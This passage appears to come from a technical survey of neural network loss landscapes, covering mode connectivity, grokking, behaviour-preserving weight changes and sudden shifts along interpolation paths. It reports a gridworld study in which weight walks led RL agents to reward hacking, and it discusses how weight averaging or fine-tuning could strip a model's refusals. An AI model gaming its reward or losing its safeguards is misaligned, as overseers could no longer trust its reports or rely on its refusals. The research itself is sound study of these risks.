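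They define two models as sharing a mechanism if the same changes to the input leave both models' loss unaffected. Moving the box ruins the accuracy of a network that relies on it, but barely affects one that relies on the object.

Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. The loss stayed low along the curved paths only for the kind of pictures used to find them, and accuracy on altered pictures changed along these paths.

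They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two models, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering, the models must use different mechanisms. The converse doesn't hold, because a straight low-loss path can also join models with different mechanisms, as the two-weight example shows.

Part of the theory covers a network with one hidden layer that fits its training data exactly. Each neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive, and the network averages these outputs. As the weights move along a straight line, a neuron that switches on or off bends the average upwards, and no neuron can bend it downwards. The average can therefore stay constant only if the same neurons are active for the same inputs in both networks. Networks that rely on cues of different complexity need different patterns of activity, so a barrier separates them.

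The conjecture holds only if networks with the same mechanism also have matching patterns of activity. This is plausible in such a simple network but much less certain in a language model.

If the conjecture is right, gentle fine-tuning may leave a bad shortcut in place. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on plain pictures. At small and medium learning rates, a straight low-loss path still joined each network's weights before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned networks still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared on the straight path and the networks stopped relying on the box. Networks trained on pictures where the box always predicted the correct label changed mechanism even at small learning rates, probably because they had learned nothing about the objects that they could reuse.

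### Fine-tuning across a barrier

Lubana and colleagues turned this into a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It trains on 2,500 plain pictures and adds two terms to the loss:

- **Barrier term:** pick a random point on the straight line back to the original weights, and push the loss on boxed pictures at that point towards 1.
- **Invariance term:** for each class, bring the network's average internal representations of boxed and plain pictures closer together.

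The table shows accuracy for networks whose original training data had the box in 70% of pictures. A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where the box is all that remains of the original picture.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
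| Connectivity-based | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| Without the barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Without the invariance term | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

The method works well here, but it keeps most of its gain on pictures with a random box even without the barrier term. The barrier term matters more on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network still scored 88.9% on random objects with the correct box, compared with 21.2% for the full method.

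The invariance term also matters, because crossing a barrier changed the mechanism but not always to the intended one. In a third dataset, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph. Without the invariance term, accuracy was 74.6% with no cue but only 28.2% with the correct cue, so the network had learned to avoid the answer that the cue suggested.

### What later work adds

Networks joined by straight low-loss paths can still make different predictions. In a 2022 study that forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues trained several networks that shared the early part of their training. Loss was low on the lines between the networks and throughout the region they enclose. Each network was accurate, but only a small number of correct predictions were common to all of them.

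That finding depends partly on the number of networks compared. Ten networks that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes would all be right on only 35% of inputs, while any two of them would both be right on 81%.

*SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) adds that models on a path that runs along a sharp ridge may be fragile when the data change. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, note that Lubana and colleagues compared only networks produced by training. Huang's group moved along flat directions from a trained network and reached others that still solved a memory task but performed worse under disturbances or longer delays.

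### Grokking as a mismatch between two regions

Training data and held-back validation data each have a low-loss region, the set of weights whose loss on that data is below some threshold. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) use these regions to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on validation data only much later.

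In the standard example, a small transformer learns to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. Tian and colleagues trained the model on half of the 9,409 possible sums. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 passes through the data, long before validation accuracy rose. In their account, the weights first enter the training region and only later reach the part that overlaps with the validation region. The weights keep moving because the training loss can still fall after the model gets every training answer right. The loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy neared 99%.

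The training run is itself a path through weight space. The training loss stays low from the thousandth pass onwards, apart from some spikes, yet along this path the network goes from failing on new sums to getting nearly all of them right.

Tian and colleagues then kept both orders of each sum, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, in the same half of the data. The training set was the same size, but validation accuracy stayed low across ten random seeds. The overlap contains the weights that fit all 9,409 sums, so dividing the sums differently can hardly have changed it. The new split must have changed the regions outside the overlap, or the route that training took through them.

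A simpler explanation is that the new training set contained less information. A random half includes about 75% of the pairs of numbers in at least one order, while the new split includes only 50%. When Tian and colleagues varied the size of a random training set, grokking appeared somewhere between 64% and 70% coverage. When they varied how many pairs stayed together, it appeared between 65% and 68%. Coverage predicts the result well even if we ignore the regions' shape.

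Computing the regions directly is infeasible, so Tian and colleagues inferred their overlap from training runs. They tried up to 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. They sorted the runs by whether the network learned both halves together, learned the validation half later, only memorised the training half, or learned neither.

Tian and colleagues used a harder task, powers modulo 1,997, and gradually increased the range of input numbers from 97 to 1,997. Runs that only memorised disappeared, and more runs learned both halves together. They conclude that the two regions increasingly coincide as the data grow. But more runs also learned neither half, and the results depend on how training moves the weights as well as on the regions.

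Tian and colleagues also trained networks to do well on one half of the data and badly on the other. With 97 input numbers, the networks got almost everything right on the first half and almost nothing right on the second. With 1,997, the networks could barely fit either half, but the researchers acknowledge that this could mean the larger dataset is harder to learn. A mismatch between the regions makes grokking possible, but the evidence that it is the root cause is indirect.

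### Connected regions with a disconnected overlap

A connected low-loss region for a task can contain separate regions for another behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. It does its task well wherever y is between −1 and 1, a horizontal strip. It refuses harmful requests wherever (x, y) is at least 2 units from the origin.

The models at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) both do the task and refuse harmful requests. The straight path between them stays inside the strip, so the task loss stays low, but near the origin the model stops refusing. A detour around the circle would keep the refusals but leave the strip, where the model would fail at its task. The strip and the region where the model refuses are each connected, but their overlap is in two separate pieces. Averaging the two models gives the one at the origin, which does its task but complies with harmful requests.

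Juneja and colleagues saw something similar in BERT. They found a bent path between copies from the two MNLI clusters. The ordinary loss was nearly constant along this path, but the loss on HANS peaked partway. This doesn't prove that the regions of low HANS loss are separate, because another path might avoid the peak.

### Is a straight path a test of shared mechanism?

A straight low-loss path between fine-tuned copies of a language model is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The AdvBench update to Qwen2.5-7B is so short that, under Song and Zheng's bound, the barrier on ordinary text must be small even if the curvature there is high. A model could therefore lose its safeguards without a noticeable barrier.

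Models joined by a longer low-loss path can also behave differently on new inputs. Hoy and colleagues found no accuracy barrier on the trained tasks between their GRPO and evolution strategies models, but the models' MMLU scores differed by 4.5 points. Lubana and colleagues expect that a straight low-loss path could join models that use different cues of similar complexity. If so, fine-tuning could replace one simple shortcut with another without crossing a barrier.

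Two models can also compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. With (a, b) = (4, ¼) or (¼, 4), the output equals the input, but halfway between these settings a and b are both 2.125, so the output is about 4.5 times the input. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* derives further cases in which straight paths fail to keep the loss low. Fine-tuned copies of one model are less prone to this problem.

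Loss barriers between fine-tuned copies may reflect the distance between their weights more than differences in how they work. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, grouping copies by that distance also produced strong clusters that predicted their scores on HANS.

A stricter test would check that the loss stays low along the path on data where the cues point to different answers, such as pictures with the box moved, though anyone who has such data can test the two models on it directly. Barriers are more useful when nobody knows which cues to test. Juneja and colleagues found that barriers in the training loss alone predicted HANS scores, so a barrier between two fine-tuned copies is a good reason to look for inputs on which their outputs differ.

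## Do the weight changes that leave behaviour unchanged form connected sets?

A low-loss path keeps only a score fixed, so behaviour can change along it. We can also require the behaviour itself to stay the same, but "the same" has at least three meanings. Two models can give identical outputs on every possible input, give matching outputs on a chosen set of test inputs (a probe set), or just have equal scores.

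A tiny network shows how much depends on the choice. Its one hidden unit multiplies the input x by w₁, and its output layer multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is w₁w₂x. Suppose both weights start at 1 and the loss is the squared error at x = 1, where the correct answer is 1.5. The original network then has a loss of 0.25.

| What must stay the same | Condition on the weights | Separate pieces |
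|---|---|---|
| Output on every input | w₁w₂ = 1 | 2 |
| Output on a probe set that contains only x = 0 | none | 1 |
| Loss of exactly 0.25 | w₁w₂ = 1 or w₁w₂ = 2 | 4 |
| Loss of at most 2.25 | w₁w₂ between 0 and 3 | 1 |

In the top row, both weights are positive on one branch of the curve and negative on the other. Moving between the branches would take w₁ through zero, where the output is zero whatever w₂ is. Loosening the requirement that behaviour stay unchanged can join separate pieces, as the tolerance in the last row does, or add new ones, as in the second-to-last row.

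### Exact equality

Each branch of w₁w₂ = 1 is a continuous family, because we can multiply w₁ by any positive number and divide w₂ by it. The same rescaling works for any neuron that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Reordering neurons, however, moves directly from one set of weights to another, with no equivalent network in between.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* finds that for larger linear networks with l square layers that fit invertible data perfectly, the solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. Within a piece, each weight matrix's determinant keeps the same sign, because changing sign would mean passing through zero, and a matrix with determinant zero loses information that the output needs. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of a determinant, so in networks at least two neurons wide, reordering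 neurons can bring any solution into the same piece as any other.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also changes the number of connected pieces. With three layers of one weight each and a target output equal to the input, the plain network matches the target when w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂). This has a solution whenever w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, so the solutions form four pieces, one for each quadrant of the (w₁, w₂) plane. A skip connection around the first two layers changes the condition to w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂ + 1), which has a solution everywhere except on the curve w₁w₂ = −1. That curve cuts the plane into three pieces.

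A spare hidden unit joins the two branches of the tiny network completely. Let the units have incoming weights a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weights b₁ and b₂, so the output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. We start with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other unit at zero, and want to reach a₁ = b₁ = −1:

1. Raise a₂ to 1. This has no effect while b₂ is zero.
2. Raise b₂ from 0 to 1 while lowering b₁ from 1 to 0. The sum stays at 1.
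3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while b₁ is zero.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering b₂ from 1 to 0. The sum again stays at 1.
5. Return a₂ to zero.

The output equals the input at every point on this route, but the route requires a spare hidden unit. If a network needs both of its hidden units, the count above still applies and its solutions form two disconnected sets.

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. If every unit is needed, the equivalent weights are isolated points that differ only in the order of the units and in sign flips, since negating all of a tanh unit's weights doesn't change the network's output. Such a network with ten hidden units has 10! × 2¹⁰, or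 about 3.7 billion, of these points. If at least one unit is redundant, a path of straight segments connects any two points in the set. Seven segments are enough if at least half the units are redundant.

A unit is redundant if its incoming or outgoing weight is zero, or if it duplicates or mirrors another unit. Random weights almost never meet these conditions exactly, so for nearly all weight settings of a tanh network, the set of equivalent weights is disconnected. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that trained networks may differ, because training can favour functions that need fewer units. If small differences in behaviour are allowed, a nearly redundant unit could connect these weights as a fully redundant one would.

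### An exact flat direction in some transformers

Transformers with LayerNorm have an exact flat direction that we can compute from the weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a hidden state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies entry i by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned shift βᵢ. Subtracting the mean makes the entries sum to zero, so if we divide each output entry by its γᵢ and add up the results, we get the sum of βᵢ/γᵢ for every input.

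If we add any multiple of the vector (1/γ₁, 1/γ₂, …) to a row of the next layer's weight matrix, that row's output shifts by a constant, because the vector's dot product with the layer's input is the same for every input. A change to the layer's bias can cancel this shift. The resulting models form a straight line in weight space and give identical outputs on every input.

Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked for this direction in 14 transformer architectures with 160 million to 35 billion weights. In all nine LayerNorm models, with random initial weights, it matched the direction in which the normalised hidden states vary least, with a cosine of at least 0.9999. It was absent from the five models with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Qwen and Llama models use RMSNorm, so they lack this direction, but rotating the residual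 stream gives them other continuous families of weight changes that leave behaviour unchanged.

Training created additional flat directions in the LayerNorm models. These are less dependable because Shirodkar and Narayanan found them using hidden states from particular inputs, and hidden states from other inputs might vary along them.

### Flat is weaker than behaviour-preserving

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, group all weights with the same predictive behaviour into a set called a fiber. If the weights move along a smooth curve inside a fiber, any loss that depends only on this behaviour stays constant, whether it measures maths errors or harmful answers, so its slope along the curve is zero.

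A zero slope in the training loss doesn't show that a weight change leaves behaviour unchanged, because at a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, including those that change behaviour. Even a long, almost level valley can lead to a different function. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found valleys in which two neurons' incoming weights grow ever more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

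For example, if the outgoing weights are 1,000 and −1,000 and the incoming weights are 1.0005 and 0.9995, the two neurons together compute almost exactly x times the slope of the activation function at x, which neither could compute alone. The loss falls so slowly along the valley that a training run inside it appears to have settled at an ordinary flat minimum.

A straight step also moves off a curved fiber. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the direction from (1, 1) that keeps the product constant to first order raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. Changing each weight by 0.1 gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is nearly right, but changing each by 1 gives 2 × 0 = 0. To follow the curve further, we have to keep correcting the direction.

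### Walking through a behaviour-preserving set

Huang and colleagues built a method around this kind of correction, called Hessian null space continuation. It starts from a trained network θ₀ and measures how far a changed network θ has drifted from it with a function-matching loss:

L(θ) = ½ × average over probe inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output, such as its logits. Like KL divergence, the function-matching loss has zero slope at the original network, so only its curvature matters for small steps. The training loss usually still has some slope when training stops. In a test on small networks, moving along supposedly flat directions of the training loss raised that loss about tenfold, while using the function-matching loss instead kept the training loss within 10% of its starting value.

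The method repeats four steps:

1. Find directions in which the curvature of L is below a small fraction of its largest value, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment.
2. Move the weights a short way along these directions.
3. Take a few gradient steps on L to pull the outputs back towards the original ones.
4. Undo the move if the loss is above a set ceiling, and recompute the flat directions as the walk proceeds.

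The correction limits drift but doesn't remove it. With large moves, the task loss ended at 6.6 times its original value without correction and at 3.6 times with twelve correction steps per move. Smaller moves preserved behaviour better.

The walk can also be steered towards a goal, such as making the network's internal representations as different as possible. The method computes the gradient of the goal and multiplies its component along each direction of curvature λ by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where μ is the cut-off for flatness. This leaves the component unchanged where the curvature is zero, halves it at the cut-off, and reduces it to about 1% at 100 times the cut-off. When Huang and colleagues left out this factor, the network stopped working within a few dozen steps.

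### Same outputs, different insides

They first applied the method to recurrent networks with 4,611 weights. The networks' task was to remember the latest signal on each of three channels. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable internal states. After an unsteered walk, one network had no stable states left. Its internal activity kept moving within eight separate regions, but its outputs stayed correct.

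In these networks, 37% of all directions counted as flat at the strictest curvature cut-off and 96% at the loosest used in the walks. There was no gap in the curvatures to suggest a natural cut-off, so the dimension of an approximate behaviour-preserving set depends partly on which cut-off is chosen.

The next test used a vision transformer with 22 million weights, trained to classify photographs. Huang and colleagues held its outputs fixed on 512 images while pushing its internal representations away from the original ones. The weight vector moved by only 1.3% of its length, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations, the new representations were less similar to the original ones than an untrained network's were.

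The drop in accuracy doesn't explain this result. Random noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount left the CKA similarity above 0.98, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale.

They then compared walks that kept different things fixed on 512 labelled images. The table shows the share of those images that kept the same top prediction after the network's CKA similarity to the original had fallen by 0.2 and by 0.6.

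| What the walk keeps fixed | Numbers held fixed | Predictions kept, CKA down 0.2 | Predictions kept, CKA down 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits for every image | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 79.3% |

About a fifth of the predictions could change while the average loss stayed constant, because gains on some images could offset errors on others. Even when the loss on each image stayed constant, the network's outputs could change, because many different sets of logits give the same loss.

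Networks altered to match the original's outputs on the probe set also matched it fairly well on new images. They agreed with the original about as often as a network whose last stage of training was repeated with a different random seed. When the steering used another measure of similarity, agreement was lower, at about 85% on ordinary photographs and 60% on sketches. Larger probe sets improved agreement.

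### Equal reward, different strategy

For agents trained by reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues kept an estimate of the total reward fixed while steering the agent's actions away from the original ones. Keeping that estimate fixed is the loosest of the three requirements, because many different actions can earn the same reward.

One test was the boat race from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour. The agent is supposed to travel clockwise around a ring of eight tiles, four of which carry arrows. It gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise and loses 1 point per move. A hidden score, the true return, measures its net clockwise progress.

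A full lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two moves, or 4 points per eight moves. Both strategies therefore earn about 100 points in a 200-move episode, but the first completes 25 laps and the second completes none.

The researchers trained ten agents on the true return, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then changed each agent's weights step by step while holding the visible reward roughly constant. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off one tile, and their net clockwise progress fell to zero. The other seven also changed their behaviour, but less. An agent trained on the visible reward learns this exploit anyway, so the new finding is that weights for the intended strategy and for reward hacking can lie close together, with a path between them along which the visible reward barely changes.

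An altered agent that earns the same reward as the original can also cope better when conditions change. In another task, simulated flies had to find the source of a smell carried by the wind. The original agent surged into the plume, while the altered one followed its edge. When the wind changed direction partway, the altered agent reached the source more than twice as often. It also succeeded on some trials with a sparse plume or noisy wind, where the original always failed.

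### What the walks leave open

These walks trace connected sets around a single trained network, at least approximately, because the method checks the loss only at the end of each step. They don't show that all equivalent networks belong to one set. When Huang and colleagues started walks from ten separately trained memory networks, no walk came closer to another starting network than to its own. The ten networks could lie in ten separate sets or in different parts of one large set.

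None of the experiments used a language model. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the model's next-token probabilities, but computing time would be a serious obstacle. For the vision transformer, one step took about a minute, and one of the walks had 500 steps. If the time per step grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would need over five hours per step on the same processor.

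### Fine-tuning inside a behaviour-preserving set

For language models, it takes less compute to protect each layer separately. The update to a layer's weight matrix, ΔW, must map to zero every hidden state the layer receives on a set of protected texts, which leaves the model's outputs on those texts unchanged.

Weight updates that give zero on the protected hidden states form a connected set. Any weighted average of two such updates also gives zero on those states, so every model on the straight line between the two updated models gives the same outputs on the protected texts. These models are only part of the full behaviour-preserving set, which also includes models whose layers change in ways that cancel out.

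Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, turned the condition into a training method. They collected a model's hidden states while it solved maths problems and found the directions that carried 99% of their total squared length. The remaining directions form the columns of a fixed matrix N, and training adjusts only B and C in

ΔW = BCNᵀ

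The update's effect therefore depends only on a hidden state's components along the remaining directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, these averaged between 29% and 45% of all directions, depending on the type of layer.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on two Qwen2.5 models trained on maths with GRPO. They fine-tuned each model in nine separate runs, eight on commonsense tasks and one on a tool-use task, and retested its maths after each run. The table gives averages over the nine runs. "Replay" mixes some maths solutions into ordinary LoRA training, and "projected full fine-tuning" removes the protected directions from every gradient.

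| Method | 3B, new tasks | 3B, maths | 1.5B, new tasks | 1.5B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.8% | – | 80.1% |
| LoRA | 84.7% | 13.9% | 79.8% | 16.7% |
| Replay | 84.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Projected full fine-tuning | 83.9% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| Null-Basis LoRA | 84.6% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning with Null-Basis LoRA taught the new tasks almost as well as ordinary LoRA and kept nearly all of the maths score. It also preserved performance on tests that were not used to choose the directions. After fine-tuning on one set of science questions, the 3B model averaged 67.1% across five maths and science tests, compared with 67.7% before fine-tuning and 12.2% with ordinary LoRA.

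The collapse under ordinary LoRA may overstate how much ability the models lost. On GSM8K, the 3B model's score fell from 84.2% to exactly zero after training on those multiple-choice questions. A model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still get some answers right, so it had probably stopped writing out solutions or had changed its answer format. Null-Basis LoRA may therefore be preserving how the model answers as much as its ability to solve the problems.

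The condition holds only approximately, because leaving out 1% of the squared length still lets the update act on a component about 10% as long as a typical hidden state. Protection held when Fang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 99% to 80%, which leaves a component about 45% as long, but it weakened sharply at 75%. It also weakened when they estimated the directions from only 32 maths examples. Protecting the strongest directions seems to matter far more than keeping every output exactly the same.

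*Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) protects far fewer directions. In each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, its main update cannot act on the 16 strongest directions in the hidden states of the protected ability, or change the output along the 100 strongest output directions of the original weight matrix. A small additional channel can still act on the protected inputs, but only by rescaling the weaker components of the original matrix.

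In one experiment, a model was first specialised in translation between English and Chinese, then trained to convert sentences into logical forms. Its perplexity on translations rose from 4.35 to 4.74 with ordinary full fine-tuning, but only to 4.39 with Fora, which protects the strongest input directions of the hidden states. Accuracy on the new task was 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 98.7% with Fora. Protecting the strongest input directions of the weight matrix instead gave a perplexity of 4.86. A matrix's strongest directions are evidently a poor guide to which directions a particular ability uses.

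In the opposite test, a maths-trained version of the model learned translation. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.7% to 47.4% without protection and to 48.8% with Fora. The model also learned translation slightly less well with Fora. The additional channel can't explain the remaining loss of 0.9 points, because the score was the same without it. Protecting anywhere from 4 to 64 directions also made little difference. The loss may come from many weak directions outside the protected set, or from maths problems whose hidden states differ from those in the sample.

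Neither paper tested safety. Directions estimated from maths solutions constrain what a model does with the hidden states of a harmful request only where those states overlap with the directions. An update could therefore keep every protected maths answer the same and still remove the model's refusals.

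## Does behaviour change gradually or suddenly as the weights move?

A model's logits change smoothly as its weights move, but the answers that depend on them can change abruptly. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and at each position the right token competes with one other. If the right token's logit is higher by a margin m, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose also that the tokens are independent and that a weight change steadily lowers the margin at all 20 positions.

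| Margin per token | Chance of each right token | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |

As the margin falls from 6 to 3, the chance of getting each token right drops by less than five percentage points, but the chance of getting a whole 20-token answer right drops by 57. That chance falls from 90% to 10% between margins of 5.2 and 2.1. For a 200-token answer, the same fall happens between 7.5 and 4.5, so longer answers start to fail at higher margins, but their decline is not much steeper.

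Greedy decoding makes the change sudden because it always takes the most likely token. The answer in the example would be right every time until the margin reached zero, so a drop from 0.01 to −0.01 would be enough to make it wrong every time.

A benchmark averages over many questions, which hides these switches. If 1,000 answers fail at points spread evenly along a path, the score falls in a straight line. A steep fall therefore requires many answers to fail at nearly the same point. Refusals may fail together because they depend on a few similar opening words, which would help explain the steep edges of safety basins.

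### Along the line between two models

The simplest way to look for sudden changes is to multiply the fine-tuning update by a number α. Varying α moves the model along the straight line from the original weights (α = 0) to the fine-tuned ones (α = 1).

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared gains on a target task with losses in general ability. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions raised its maths score from 35.3% to 50.6% but cut its general score from 47.0% to 34.2%. Moving the weights part of the way back in a straight line towards their original values recovered general ability and kept much of the maths gain. Checkpoints saved during training offered worse trade-offs, so stopping early would not have had the same effect.

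The clearest figures are for orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the weight matrices. The finished model scored 46.9% on maths and 44.4% on general ability. With the rotation scaled back to α = 0.3, it scored 45.8% and 48.6%, keeping 90% of the maths gain with no loss of general ability. The method multiplies the rotation by √α, so this model still had about 55% of the full rotation. Moving in a straight line towards the same finished model gave only 43.9% on both measures at α = 0.3, but the weights had also moved less far, so the shape of the path may not be the only reason for the difference.

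As an update is scaled up, performance can also hold nearly steady and then fall steeply. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained a robot policy (a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements) to carry objects higher. Training 256 TinyLoRA parameters with GRPO made the robot carry objects 65 mm higher, but its success rate on eight tasks outside the training set fell from 96% to 54%. With the update scaled to 0.60 of its full size, the robot still carried objects 32 mm higher and succeeded 93% of the time.

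The first 60% of the update therefore lowered the success rate by three points, and the rest lowered it by 39. If the damage had grown with the square of the distance, the first 60% would have lowered it by about 15. A robot completes a task only if a long series of movements all go well, so its success rate probably drops late for the same reason that the chance of a correct 20-token answer does.

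The shape of the trade-off also depended on the optimizer. Tcheng and Zhu trained another 256-parameter update with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts how widely it searches along each parameter. They then scaled both updates back until success on the other tasks reached 90%. The GRPO update kept 56% of its effect on carrying height, while the CMA-ES update kept only 8%. Each result comes from a single training run.

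Tcheng and Zhu call the more favourable GRPO curve concave and the CMA-ES curve convex. Huang and colleagues seem to use the words the other way round, calling their favourable interpolation curves convex and the training trajectory concave.

### Smooth accuracy, sudden changes in style

A model's accuracy can change smoothly even when the way it answers changes suddenly. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) mixed the weights of two versions of Qwen3-4B, an instruct version that answers directly and a thinking version that reasons at length first. The table gives averages over five maths tests.

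| Weight given to the thinking version | Accuracy | Answer length, relative to the thinking version | Answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

As the mixing weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of answers with thinking goes from none to all. Accuracy changes smoothly, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the mixing weight controls reasoning smoothly fits accuracy but not how often the model thinks.

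The switch to thinking happens at different points along the line for different questions. Halfway along, 83% of answers to GSM8K questions included thinking, compared with 50% for AIME 2024, a much harder competition. The contrast was stronger for two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the figures were 71% and 0% halfway along the line, and 99% and 50% at 0.7 of the way. Averaging over tests therefore makes the change look more gradual than it is on any single test.

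Other studies of similar mixtures describe more abrupt changes in behaviour. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, divide the path into three stages with distinct styles of reasoning. *M2A* (2026) reports that reasoning length changes unevenly and can collapse abruptly with several existing merging methods.

An update can also be scaled beyond its trained size. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in its non-thinking setting, where the prompt already contains an empty, closed thinking block. The original model never wrote another closing marker in 1,260 answers. An extra marker appeared in 6% of answers when the update was multiplied by 1.5 and in 51% when it was tripled. Accuracy on AIME problems was 43% with the update at its trained size and as much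 as 72% with the update scaled up, close to the original model's 74% in its thinking setting.

A steady rise in one logit could produce this pattern. A token that is 8 logits below the leading one appears about once in 3,000 samples. At 3 logits below, it appears about 5% of the time, and when the two are level, half the time. A behaviour can therefore seem absent over a long stretch of the path even though its logit is rising.

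Loss on ordinary text usually changes much more smoothly. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested weights along the lines between base models and their post-trained versions. They did the same for smaller student models, made by removing about half the layers and training the rest to imitate the full model. In both cases, loss on the Pile, a large text collection, rose towards the post-trained end without a sharp barrier.

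In that study, performance dropped sharply at some intermediate model sizes. But those models were built by replacing a student's layers with blocks of layers from the full model, which is a much bigger change than a small step along a line in weight space.

### How to tell a transition from an effect of the score

Researchers have had a similar debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of score creates the jumps. Exact-match accuracy jumps while token probabilities improve smoothly, according to the summary of their argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

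*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice exams improved abruptly once pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured by the probability of the right choice or by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Those scores are continuous, but they depend on the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, which can make a steady change look sudden. A stricter test would plot the logit margin, which removes this effect.

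*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to that test. It compares small addition models trained from different random seeds, scoring each by its highest loss on any single token of the answer. This loss has no pass/fail threshold and rises steadily as the model assigns the correct token a lower probability. The models still formed separate clusters, so marking answers right or wrong cannot be the whole explanation. But the result does not show how quickly a single model moves from one cluster to the other.

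In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's state when a control such as temperature crosses a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that physicists track this change with an order parameter, a quantity that describes the state. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and grows continuously from zero in a second-order transition.

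The logits of a finite network made of continuous operations change continuously with its weights, so any apparent jump in them becomes a slope when measured in fine enough steps. When a score changes suddenly, the logits and internal activations may also be changing unusually fast over a short distance, or only the score may be. Testing more points within the steep stretch would help distinguish these cases, as would checking whether several continuous measures bend at the same place.

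A smooth change can still matter in practice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that rising from below a task's baseline to above it is significant even on a continuous measure.

### Sharp jumps between near-synonyms

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni looked for phase transitions during fine-tuning itself in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained five models with 70 to 410 million weights on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt" or "longing" and "yearning". The loss can fall throughout training without the correct word ever becoming more probable than its rival.

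Their order parameter combines the model's probabilities with the similarity between tokens:

Φ = Σ pᵢ(Gᵢg² − Gᵢc²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, g is the correct word and c is the competing word. G is the cosine between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. If g and c share all the probability, Φ is (p_g − p_c)(1 − G_gc²), which is positive when the correct word is more probable.

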